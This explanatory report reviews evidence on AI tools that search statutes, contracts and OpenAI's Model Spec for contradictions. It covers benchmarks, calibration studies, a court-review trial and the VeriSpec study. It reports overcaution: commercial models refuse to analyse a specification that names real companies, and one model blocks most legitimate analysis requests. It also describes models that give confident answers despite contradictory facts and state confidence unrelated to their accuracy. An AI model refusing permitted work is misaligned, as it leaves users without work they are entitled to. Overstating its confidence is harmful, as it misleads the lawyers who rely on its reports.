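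Section 121 lets people exclude some of the profit from tax when they sell their home. The limit is $250,000 for one person and $500,000 for a married couple who meet certain conditions. People who sell early for a reason such as a new job get a reduced limit. The section bases the reduction on the individual or the joint limit, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't specify which limit applies to a couple when only one spouse qualifies in full.

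In the test case, a husband has owned and lived in a house since 1996. His wife moves in in January 1999, and they sell the house a year later because her place of work changes. If the law treats them separately, he gets the full individual limit and she gets half of hers, because she has lived there for one of the required two years:

- $250,000 + (12/24 × $250,000) = $375,000

On the other reading, the researchers put the exclusion at $500,000.

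The researchers tried three plain prompts, each more specific than the one before. A legally trained evaluator also scored how many of the three relevant rules each answer identified and applied.

| What the prompt told GPT-4o | Result | Relevant rules covered |
|---|---|---|
| To find any inconsistencies in the section | Missed the known one | Two of three |
| That two rules both apply in some situation and sometimes give different outcomes | Reported a different conflict | One of three |
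| That the phrase "whichever is applicable" seems inconsistent | Found it | Three of three |

The study reports this as 33% accuracy, but GPT-4o succeeded only when the researchers named the phrase. It failed both times it had to search for the inconsistency. Document length is a poor explanation for these failures, because the model had only one section to read.

Attaching a translation of the section into Prolog, a programming language for logic, did not improve the result, and GPT-4o again succeeded only with the third prompt. One answer marked wrong did identify part of the real problem, which is that the rule for reduced limits did not fit clearly with the rule that adds the spouses' limits together. In the other half of the study, the researchers developed a Prolog program with GPT-5's help. After they corrected four errors in it, the program reliably reproduced the known inconsistency.

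This is weak evidence about models in general. The researchers tested one superseded model on one inconsistency and ran each prompt once in the main test, although pilot runs had given similar reasoning each time.

The case also shows why a checker needs more than the statute. An Internal Revenue Service (IRS) regulation has since settled the question by adding the spouses' separate limits together, which gives $375,000 here. A report of the inconsistency would still be useful to someone redrafting section 121, because its wording remains unclear. But a taxpayer who received only that report would wrongly think the amount was still in doubt.

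### Outdated rules are not contradictions

Outdated, redundant and contradictory rules can all be worth fixing, but a reviewer needs different evidence for each. The examples below come from San Francisco.

| Defect | Example | What a reviewer has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | An official must report every two years on zones for newspaper racks | The city no longer has the racks |
| Redundant | An agency owes reports under an 80-year-old rule and under newer ones | The newer reports cover the same ground |
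| Contradictory | A city rule requires workers to be citizens, and federal law bans citizenship discrimination | Both rules apply, nobody can follow both, and nothing reconciles them |

An outdated rule may not conflict with any other rule, and a redundant rule usually agrees with the one it duplicates. The number of words a government deletes is therefore weak evidence of how well its software finds contradictions.

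### San Francisco's search for required reports

According to Apolitical's *STARA*, the San Francisco review began when one department asked the City Attorney's Office which of the department's reporting rules were outdated or duplicated. The office used STARA, a tool from Stanford University's RegLab, to expand the search to every report that the city's laws require.

STARA splits the laws into separate provisions and adds to each the headings, definitions and cross-references it depends on. A language model then classifies every provision. This reduces the risk that the model will stop before the end of the list.

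The search produced a list of 528 required reports. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) describes how city lawyers and departments then decided which ones still served a purpose. They counted 488 that could be amended. In June 2025, the City Attorney proposed deleting 140 of these, changing 34 and keeping the other 314 as they were. STARA's task was to find required reports, not to judge whether they were useful, so the 314 were not false alarms.

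Neither the city's statement nor RegLab's policy brief gives an error rate for the list of 528. The researchers tested STARA's precision and recall in a separate paper, *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues). In their brief, they claim that the system makes leading models up to three times as accurate on complex searches of statutes.

A search for the city's commissions provides a partial check on recall. STARA helped find all 111 known commissions and 33 more. If all 33 are real, the two-reviewer method gives an estimated total of 111 × 144 / 111 = 144, leaving none to find. This estimate may be too low because the known commissions were probably the easiest to find.

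RegLab also compared STARA, its own system, with competing products. Westlaw's AI survey tool returned 121 provisions that do not exist, more than half of its results. RegLab had a stake in the result, but anyone can confirm these errors by looking up the citations.

### Virginia and Ohio

In July 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered a review in which an AI tool would scan all the state's regulations and guidance documents. The tool was to flag redundant rules, wordy passages and regulations that contradict a statute, according to *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025). State agencies were responsible for deciding what to change.

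Over the four years to January 2026, Virginia agencies streamlined 35.7% of the requirements in their regulations, sometimes by making them less strict, and cut 49.7% of the words in their guidance. They had already reached 26.8% and 47.9% when the governor issued the order. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management attributes the cut in guidance almost entirely to removing whole documents. The AI tool suggested shortening most guidance documents by 10% to 50%, but many agencies ran out of time to make further changes.

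The main part of the office's report gives no error rate and no count of the contradictions that the tool flagged or that agencies confirmed. It does identify incomplete citations as one cause of false alarms. Each section of the state's regulations cites at least one statute that authorises it, but the citations often omit relevant statutes and almost never include federal law. The tool therefore has to search all Virginia and federal law, which the office describes as "prone to producing false positives". Complete citations would let the tool compare each regulation with only the relevant statutes.

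Ohio started using RegExplorer, a tool from the consulting firm Deloitte, in 2020. At the launch, Lt. Gov. Husted's office said the software would narrow the work for human analysts by identifying rules that might be outdated, conflicting or redundant. A small team of staff reviewed the flagged rules by hand, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ohio Is Using AI to Cut Red Tape. DOGE Should Too*.

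Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024) reports that the office credited this work with removing 2.2 million of the code's roughly 17.4 million words by the end of 2023. In *AI Can Be a Force for Deregulation*, Husted (2025) wrote that the state was on track to remove about five million. His examples include thousands of pages of rules for lottery games that no longer exist, and duplicate wording in building and fire codes. He gives no error rate and does not separate conflicting rules from outdated ones.

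Deleting this much text can also break cross-references in the rules that remain.

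## How far can a report of no conflict be trusted?

Suppose a lawyer gives a model the sample agreement and its answer mentions no conflict. The model may not have been asked to look for one, or it may have looked, missed the conflict between clauses 3 and 7, and still described the agreement as consistent with great confidence. In either case, the lawyer may feel reassured and read the agreement less carefully than usual. A better instruction can help when the model wasn't asked to look for conflicts, but it doesn't prevent unwarranted confidence or keep the lawyer checking.

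### Silence from a model that nobody asked to check

Most questions about a document aren't about conflicts. Someone who asks when invoices are due under the sample agreement may get the answer "30 days", which is correct under clause 3 but doesn't mention clause 7.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, measured how often this happens in short tax cases. They altered 91 cases from SARA, the US tax dataset in LegalBench, in two ways. In 78 altered versions, they removed a number the calculation needs, such as the taxpayer's income. In another 108, they inserted a sentence that contradicts a stated fact. For example, one case states that Alice and Bob file separate tax returns for 2017, and the inserted sentence states that they file jointly.

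Six models received each case with the statute and had to reply with the tax due or a code meaning that the facts do not determine it. In a separate request, each model only had to say whether the facts were sufficient and consistent.

| Model | Sound cases answered correctly | No answer when a fact was missing | No answer when facts conflicted | Conflict reported when asked to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
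| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 59.8% | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 85.0% | 43.2% | 77.2% |

The four models that did well on the sound cases almost always gave an amount when the facts conflicted. In 63% to 76% of those cases, the amount was within 10% of the correct answer to the original case. GPT-5 mini calculated Alice's tax as $6,621 with or without the contradictory sentence. But when asked to check the same facts, it pointed out that they described both joint and separate filing.

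Most models withheld an answer more than half the time when a number was missing, but Qwen3.7-Plus did so only 27% of the time. It answered "$0", which is no safer than any other unsupported amount, in up to 47% of these cases. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number leaves a gap in the calculation, whereas a contradiction gives the model two values, and it can continue with either. They didn't record the models' reasoning, so this explanation is untested.

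GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made so many errors on sound cases that their answers to the contradictory ones reveal little. The models had to answer with a single number, which may have left these two too little room to work through the arithmetic. The format may also have made all six models less likely to report a conflict, because a model that noticed one could signal it only by giving no amount. In an ordinary conversation, it might have given the amount with a warning. The format is realistic for software that passes the figure straight to another program.

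The researchers then combined the two requests, so that a program discards the calculated amount whenever the check reports a contradiction. With the check added, the six models withheld an answer in 71% to 83% of the contradictory cases, and their accuracy on sound cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points. Solving each case three times and looking for disagreement exposed only 11% to 35% of the contradictions for the four stronger models. The comparison puts repetition at a slight disadvantage, because four of the six models ran at a setting that keeps their answers nearly constant.

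The check still missed between about a sixth and a third of the contradictions, even though each case is short and each inserted sentence directly contradicts another. In a contract with hundreds of clauses, the model would have much more to search. The same model also did both the solving and the checking, so anything it misunderstood while solving could mislead it while checking.

Detection also varied with the kind of conflict. The four stronger models recognised 95% to 97% of the conflicts about joint or separate filing, but only 30% to 59% of those about dependents. Some of the conflicts about dependents may not be real, because a taxpayer can have a child who doesn't legally count as a dependent. In those cases, a model that accepted both statements would be right.

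The check also could not serve as a general test of whether a case was sound. On average, the models reported a missing fact in 80% of the unaltered cases, usually because the description left out something a strict reader might want, such as the taxpayer's age. The combined system works only because it ignores reports of missing facts and acts on contradictions.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a lawyer asks a model to find conflicts in a contract and it reports none. How much this should reassure the lawyer depends on what share of contracts have no conflicts, and on how often the model reports none in a contract that has one.

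For illustration, take 1,000 contracts, of which 40% are clean. That is also the share of signed contracts in which Spellbook's tool flagged nothing, although some of those probably had defects that the tool missed. If a clean contract passes 80% of the time and a defective one 40% of the time, then:

- clean contracts that pass = 400 × 0.8 = 320
- defective contracts that pass = 600 × 0.4 = 240
- chance that a passing contract is clean = 320 / (320 + 240) ≈ 57%

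Passing raises the chance that a contract is clean only from 40% to 57%. Of the 560 contracts that pass, 240 have a defect.

A model could easily produce these rates. Suppose each defective contract has one defect, the model finds half of the defects, and it raises a false alarm in 20% of contracts, whether clean or not. A defective contract passes if the model misses its defect and raises no false alarm, which happens 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time. False alarms reduce the number of passes equally in both groups, so they cancel out. If *c* is the share of contracts that are clean and *r* is the model's recall:

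- chance that a passing contract is clean = c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − r))

| Recall | If 40% of contracts are clean | If 90% of contracts are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 90% |
| 50% | 57% | 95% |
| 70% | 69% | 97% |
| 90% | 87% | 99% |
| 96.5% | 95% | 99.6% |

In the first group of contracts, a lawyer who wants to be 95% sure that a contract the model passes has no conflicts needs a model with 96.5% recall. Only one model on ContractScrub reached 75%. In the second group, a model with 50% recall gives the same 95% assurance, but most of that assurance comes from how few of the contracts contain conflicts. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 95% of the contracts its tool passed were free of conflicts, even if the tool had contributed very little.

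A model is less likely to report no defects in a contract that has several than in a contract that has one. If it has a 50% chance of finding each of three defects independently, it misses all three only 12.5% of the time. But a report that lists one defect doesn't rule out others. A lawyer may correct that one and treat the contract as clean while the other two remain.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate for the check on tax cases. Averaged over the six models, the check reported no contradiction in 97.5% of the sound cases and 23% of the contradictory ones. If 40% of a set of similar cases were sound, a case with no reported contradiction would have about a 74% chance of being sound.

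### When the model states how sure it is

A model can also give a confidence with its report, such as "95% sure that there are no conflicts". Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 95 of every 100 answers given with 95% confidence are correct. If the model in the example gave 95% confidence each time it reported no conflicts, only 57% of those reports would be correct.

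The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

- expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

There is one group here, so the error is |0.57 − 0.95| = 0.38. A score of zero is perfect, but the confidence may still not be much use, because it also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can score zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. If the model put 57% on every pass, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the lawyer would still not know which contracts to reread.

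Measurements on legal questions are not encouraging. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. The last column of the table is calculated from the published totals.

| Chatbot | Correct verdicts | Average confidence | Errors with confidence of 9 or 10 |
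|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 of 60 | 9.4 | 4 of 7 |
| Perplexity | 46 of 60 | 8.8 | 9 of 14 |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 | 9.1 | 19 of 19 |

All of Meta AI's errors came with a confidence of at least 9. The prompt probably contributed to this high confidence, because it told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. John and colleagues acknowledge this and don't present the figures as a formal measure of calibration. Sixty problems are also too few for a precise comparison.

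The test in Demir (2026), *Commit or Abstain?*, is closer to a search that should find nothing. A model reads a passage from a US court opinion and picks which of five statements describes the ruling that the passage cites. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer. Six language models still picked a statement in 38% to 86% of those questions.

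In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna also stated its confidence. When no statement was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its expected calibration error was 0.29. Discarding answers with confidence below 0.90 removed many of the wrong picks, so the confidence was of some use. But Demir needed questions with known answers to find that cutoff, and a firm would need such questions about its own contracts.

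Two decision models scored 0.07 and 0.08 on the same questions. Decision models are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. They were still unreliable despite their good calibration. In the full test, Jev, the most cautious of the four that Demir tried, picked a statement in 30% of the questions that had no correct one and answered "none of these" in 26% of the questions that had one.

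Models differ widely in document checking as well. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked twelve models whether bibliographic references were real. Calibration error was 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.316 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% of the real references, the lowest rate of the twelve, but it missed more than half of the false ones and had a calibration error of 0.297. A user who saw how rarely it raised false alarms could easily trust it too much when it flagged nothing.

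A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to its calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Another general study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that overconfidence grew as tasks became harder. If the same is true of contracts, models will be most overconfident where conflicts are hardest to find.

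One reason may be that the confidence a model states does not directly reflect its internal evidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that its stated confidence is almost unrelated to this signal. Training models to follow instructions also tends to raise their stated confidence. The researchers could reduce the error by reading the internal signal and adjusting the output to match, but this requires access to the model's internals, and a law firm using a commercial service normally has only the stated number.

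No model in these tests was asked how sure it was that a contract contained no conflicts. Until someone tests whether such estimates are accurate, a model's claim to be "95% sure" is weaker evidence than its measured recall.

### When people rely on the result

A lawyer usually reads the contract as well, so the overall result depends on how the model's report changes that reading. Suppose a lawyer working alone finds 60% of the conflicts, and a model finds 50%. If the lawyer reads just as carefully after the model reports no conflict, and is as likely to find the conflicts the model missed as any others, together they find 50% + 0.6 × 50% = 80%. If the lawyer skims and finds only 20% of what the model missed, the total is 60%, so using the model saves time but catches no more conflicts than the lawyer would alone. If the lawyer finds less than 20% of what the model missed, the total falls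 below 60%.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how this works in practice. A default judgment is a ruling for one side because the other did not respond. Before issuing one in a debt case, the Superior Court of Los Angeles has to check that the creditor's papers meet certain requirements, and its staff have about four minutes per case.

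The researchers built a tool based on GPT-4.1 that judges whether each requirement is satisfied and quotes the supporting passages. A program confirms that the quotations are in the file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool, and gave each student 12 real cases. The files averaged about 55 pages, and students had up to ten minutes per case. The answer key for each case was the majority judgment of three other reviewers.

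Students with the tool were right about 94% of the time on the average requirement, compared with about 88% for students without it. They took about 37 seconds, compared with 49 for the other group. The table shows the five requirements that some cases failed. The numbers of defects found are calculated from the published recall figures.

| Requirement | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy of tool alone | Accuracy with tool | Defects found without tool | Defects found with tool |
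|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Amount requested is consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

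In total, students found 75% of the defects without the tool and 84% with it. Most of the gain came from the third requirement, which is the most like conflict checking because it involves comparing two documents. The paper describes that gain as one or two cases, but its recall figures imply six. Overall accuracy on that requirement hardly improved, because students with the tool also rejected more valid cases.

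Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes, but on most requirements they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that students without the tool had judged correctly. The losses from this overreliance were smaller than the gains from accepting correct recommendations.

The experiment may not represent busy court staff, because the students had more than twice as long per case and a checklist to follow. When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, which may have hurt the slower group's results more. Human approval can also be unreliable. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, but Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment.

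A lawyer can't check a report of no conflict as easily as these students could check the tool's answers. When the tool said that a requirement was satisfied, a student could often confirm it in seconds by reading the quoted passage. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI help is most promising where checking an answer is faster than finding one. But no single passage can show that a contract is free of conflicts, so the lawyer would have to repeat the search to confirm the report properly.

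Worledge and colleagues summarise earlier trials with law students, which tested other kinds of work. In 2024, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 students drafting assignments and found that access to GPT-4 saved a lot of time but changed quality little or not at all. Also in 2024, Nielsen and colleagues tested two aids with 206 students reading legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, and the drafting trial provides little evidence about whether people notice a missed defect.

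People may also need to see a model fail before they check it carefully. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they verified citations from AI tools. Students who had come across invented citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The survey can't show which came first, since students who check more will also find more invented citations. A lawyer can expose an invented citation by searching a legal database, but a missed conflict between clauses may stay hidden until the parties have a dispute, so a lawyer can use an unreliable checker for years without learning to distrust it.

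As a precaution, the lawyer can write down their own findings before seeing the model's, so that a report of no conflict can't influence their first reading. They can also use the two lists to estimate how many defects remain, using the two-reviewer method.

### What a report should disclose

"No conflicts found" leaves out almost everything a lawyer needs to know. For a repaired version of the sample agreement, a more useful report would read something like this:

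> The system compared all 78 pairs of clauses in the draft of 3 March and reported no contradictions, but it gave no verdict on two pairs because they depend on a schedule it did not receive. It did not look for missing provisions or compare the agreement with outside law. In a test on similar contracts, it found 28 of 40 planted contradictions (70%, 95% interval 55% to 82%).

The first sentence gives the version, the kind of defect and the method. If the system had read the agreement in two pieces, or compared only the pairs of clauses that a search retrieved, the report would need to include that so the lawyer could concentrate on the clauses the system never compared. The list of things the system did not check is useful for the same reason.

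An evaluation should count pairs without a verdict separately, because a system can improve its scores by giving no verdict on the hard ones. Alongside each tool's scores, Kim and colleagues publish the share of references on which it gave a verdict. They also recalculate the results with every undecided reference counted as false.

The recall figure has to come from tests of the system as it currently runs, on the same kind of defect in similar documents. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate on Kim and colleagues' references rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, which they attribute to the hosted service and not to the test. A report should therefore include the exact model, its settings and the date of the test. A vendor that has never measured recall should say so, and leave out any confidence score it has not compared with known errors.

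Recall should be reported with a false-alarm rate, and Demir's results illustrate the trade-off. When he accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%. But the share of questions sent to a person even though a correct answer was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. He argues that the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should choose between such settings. A firm reviewing a billion-dollar merger may accept 50 false alarms to catch one more conflict, but a small business renewing an office lease may not.

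The report could also list the apparent conflicts that the system dismissed, with its reasons. If several of those reasons turned out to be wrong, the check would deserve little trust.

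## Which of these failures appear when a model checks a model specification?

Most of the evidence comes from VeriSpec, a system that Xie and colleagues tested on OpenAI's Model Spec in 2026. In VeriSpec, a language model reads the rules and looks for conflicts, much as it would in a contract. An older approach gives difficult requests to several models and looks for defects where their answers differ.

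### How the Model Spec ranks its rules

The Model Spec has an equivalent of an order-of-precedence clause. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) gives each section one of five authority levels: root, system, developer, user or guideline. A rule at a higher level prevails over one at a lower level. Users and developers can't override root or system rules. They can override a user-level rule only explicitly, but context can also override a guideline. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even if the user never mentions swearing.

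Other passages cover conflicts within a level. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. More generally, it should look for conflicts between instructions and resolve them by considering higher-level authority and the overall purpose of the situation.

### How VeriSpec works

Xie and colleagues used the edition of 18 August 2026, which has the same five levels. Their system has six steps:

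1. Replace the names of OpenAI and its models with invented ones, because commercial models often refuse to analyze a specification that contains the real names.
2. Mark every statement that tells the assistant how to behave. OpenAI's text already contained 279 codes, nearly all beside such statements, and Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, added 126.
3. Turn each marked statement into a rule with four parts: its code, its authority level, a precondition (when the rule applies) and a postcondition (what the assistant must then do).
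4. Attach the context needed to interpret the rule, such as examples, definitions, exceptions and guidance on trade-offs.
5. Sort the rules by topic within each authority level and merge the small groups. This produced 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules.
6. Give each group to Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, and ask for conflicts. Repeat this five times.

One of the 405 rules covers tasks that transform text, such as translation. Its precondition is that the assistant has such a task, and its postcondition is that the assistant changes only what the user or developer asked it to change.

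Two rules are inconsistent if they have the same authority level and there is a possible situation in which both apply but no response complies with both. In symbols, with A for authority level, P for precondition, Q for postcondition, s for the situation and C for the combined context of the two rules:

- A₁ = A₂, and for some s, P₁(s, C) and P₂(s, C) hold but no response satisfies both Q₁(s, C) and Q₂(s, C)

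Apart from the condition about authority, this is close to this report's definition of a genuine conflict in contracts. To report a conflict, Claude Opus 5 had to describe a specific situation in which two rules conflict, explain why no response could satisfy both, and argue that the context did not resolve the conflict.

Grouping the rules by topic greatly reduced the number of comparisons. The 405 rules make 81,810 pairs, of which 27,589 are at the same authority level. If every group had 16 rules, the median size, the 32 groups would contain only about 3,840 pairs. Because 162 of the rules belong to several topics, the grouping is less likely to separate two rules that interact. As a check, Xie and colleagues found that rules linked by a cross-reference shared a topic about seven times as often as random pairs. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many conflicting pairs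 the grouping separated.

### Could a reasonable reader reconcile the five conflicts?

The five runs produced 17 reports, which the researchers merged into 13 possible conflicts. Two reviewers separately judged each one, then discussed any disagreements. They confirmed five of the 13, so precision was 38.5%.

| Witness situation | One rule | The other rule | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local law makes the assistant leave something out and forbids it to mention the omission | Stay within applicable law | Tell the user about legally required omissions | System |
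| A user wants comments added to code with a syntax error, and only code in reply | Change only what the user asked to change | Code meant to run should typically have no syntax errors | User |
| A developer's program needs only the translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" | Transform the text without comment | Point out false premises in a request | User |
| A user wants a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal | State clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong | Help with creative work without imposing a point of view | User |
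| A user describes putting a child at risk and writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom" | The assistant may be polite about self-image concerns | The assistant should not flatter the user | User |

In the code case, suppose the user's program is missing a closing bracket. If the assistant only adds the comments, it returns code that doesn't run. If it also adds the bracket, it makes a change the user didn't request. It can't explain the problem in a separate note, because the user wants only code.

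There are several ways to reconcile the two rules. The rule about syntax errors contains the word "typically", so it allows exceptions. It also covers "generated code", and the assistant didn't generate the faulty line. The assistant could also leave the code unchanged and mention the missing bracket in one of the comments the user asked for. Xie and colleagues argue that the guidance on transformations rules out an explanation when the user wants only the output. That excludes a separate note, but it's less clear that it excludes a comment inside the code.

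A reader could also reach the opposite answer from the user's purpose, because people who want comments on a program usually want the program to run. The Model Spec's general instruction to consider the purpose therefore doesn't settle the case. If such an instruction were enough to reconcile any two rules, almost nothing in the document could count as a conflict. It is a close call whether this case counts as a conflict, and adding a sentence on how to handle errors in the user's own code would resolve it.

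The translation case is a weaker example of a conflict, because a request to translate a sentence doesn't assume that the sentence is true. On this reading, the rule about false premises applies to questions such as "Why did New Zealand choose Canberra as its capital?" but not to the translation request. The wording may still need attention. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August edition clarified how assistants should handle false premises, so the conflict may have arisen from a recent amendment.

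The case of the worried mother doesn't seem to meet the researchers' definition. One rule says only that the assistant *may* be polite in a certain way, so an assistant that doesn't give the reassurance complies with both that rule and the rule against flattery. Contract researchers have the same difficulty when they count an obligation and a permission as a conflict.

The slavery case depends on whether a request for fiction counts as a question about human rights. The conflict over legal omissions is the most convincing of the five. If the law forbids any mention of the omission, the assistant must either break the law or hide the omission from the user.

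Xie and colleagues shortened the rules they quoted, but the reviewers had the surrounding context and may have been able to answer these objections. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports and began internal discussions, but they may not have accepted each one as a defect. If a stricter reader confirmed only the legal and code cases, precision would be 15%.

The reviewers rejected every report about root rules or guidelines, although these two levels contain 298 of the 405 rules. The ranking system may explain this. Root rules are mostly prohibitions, and an assistant can usually comply with two prohibitions by doing nothing. Context can override guidelines, so the witness situation may show which of two guidelines should yield.

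### What the simpler methods missed

Xie and colleagues also ran five simpler methods, five times each, with Claude Opus 5. "Proof" in the table means the model had to provide the witness situation and the two arguments.

| Method | Proof required | Reported | Confirmed | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, given to a programming agent | No | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| Whole document, in one prompt | No | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
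| Original text, one section at a time | Yes | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| Extracted rules, grouped by section | Yes | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| VeriSpec's groups, questioned directly | No | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec | Yes | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

The two methods that used the whole document produced 25 reports, and all were wrong. Typically, the model flagged a tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception. For example, it reported that a permission to transform text conflicted with the bans on certain content, but the passage on transformations explicitly extends the permission to output that would otherwise be restricted.

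Both section-based methods found only the conflict over legal omissions, whose two rules are in the same section. They couldn't have found the code conflict because its two rules are in different sections. Chunking a contract causes the same problem.

The two whole-document methods also missed the conflict over legal omissions, even though its two rules are close together, so distance doesn't explain why they failed. The model may have stopped searching too early or chosen the wrong pairs to examine. The comparison with VeriSpec can't show how much grouping alone would have helped, because the whole-document methods received no groups of related rules and also didn't have to prove the conflicts they reported. A whole-document prompt that required a witness situation might have done better.

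The comparison with direct questioning is better controlled, because direct questioning used the same rules, context and groups as VeriSpec and differed only in whether proof was required. Most of direct questioning's 218 false alarms involved an explicit exception, a worked example, a ranking or a response that satisfied both rules.

VeriSpec also found more real conflicts (five instead of three), which is surprising because requiring proof would normally make a model report fewer. Perhaps having to invent a witness situation made the model consider cases it would otherwise have missed, but a difference this small could easily be luck.

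Model use cost $15.82 per confirmed conflict with direct questioning and $11.12 with VeriSpec. As with contracts, the time reviewers spend on false alarms matters more than this cost. At five minutes per report, each reviewer would need more than 18 hours to check 221 reports and about an hour to check 13.

### The limits of the test

The team that built VeriSpec also judged its reports. Xie and colleagues do not say how often the two reviewers agreed, or whether the reviewers knew which method had produced each report. Even if every verdict is right, with only 13 reports the 95% interval for precision runs from about 18% to 64%.

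VeriSpec was tested on one document and depends on features of that document, especially its labelled authority levels. The researchers write that the method would also work on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but they haven't tried it. They also had to choose a model that would do the work. Claude Fable 5.1 blocked most of the requests because of restrictions on cybersecurity content, and GPT-6 Astra gave results similar to Claude Opus 5's but cost more.

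VeriSpec compares rules only at the same authority level, which excludes about two-thirds of all pairs. The researchers exclude these pairs because the higher rule prevails when two levels conflict. The assistant can therefore determine which rule to follow, but OpenAI might still want to know about the conflict. A higher rule could override a lower one in situations where OpenAI wanted the lower one to apply, or so often that the lower one has no effect. The definition also covers only pairs, so it leaves out conflicts that arise from three rules together.

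Errors in the early steps can also hide a conflict. A program checked that every code had a rule and that every rule was linked to its source, but it couldn't check whether Claude Code had interpreted the source correctly. If a precondition is too narrow, the verifier may conclude that the rule doesn't apply, and so miss the conflict.

The most important gap is recall. Nobody planted errors in the Model Spec or had experts search it independently, so the number of real conflicts is unknown. The published counts do, however, put a limit on how much a single run found. The eight rejected reports must account for at least eight of the 17 original ones, which leaves at most nine for the five confirmed conflicts. In five runs, there were 25 chances to report a confirmed conflict:

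- average share of the confirmed conflicts found per run ≤ 9 / 25 = 36%

A single run therefore found fewer than two of the five conflicts on average. Its true recall is probably lower, because this calculation leaves out any conflict that all five runs missed.

Xie and colleagues write that the number of possible conflicts levelled off at the fifth run. But at least nine of the 13 appeared only once, so a sixth run might well have found more.

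A tester could plant conflicts in the Model Spec, for example by deleting an exception that reconciles two rules, or use old versions with conflicts that OpenAI later fixed.

### Looking for defects in how models behave

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from models' behavior rather than the specification's text in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They reasoned that models trained to follow a contradictory or unclear specification would receive mixed signals and handle the same request differently.

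The researchers took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The models also wrote versions that pushed harder toward one value or the other, which brought the total to more than 410,000 requests.

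Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favoring it. The researchers used these scales to score every answer on both values. Their measure of disagreement is the larger of the two standard deviations, which show how widely the models' scores are spread:

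- disagreement = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2)

A score of 1.5 or more counted as high disagreement. At that level, at least two models are three or more points apart on one of the values.

Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the answers against the April 2025 edition of the Model Spec. Each judge read the whole document and decided whether an answer from one of five OpenAI models complied. The table shows the majority verdicts for samples of 1,000 requests. "Flagged" means that the judges found an answer non-compliant or ambiguous.

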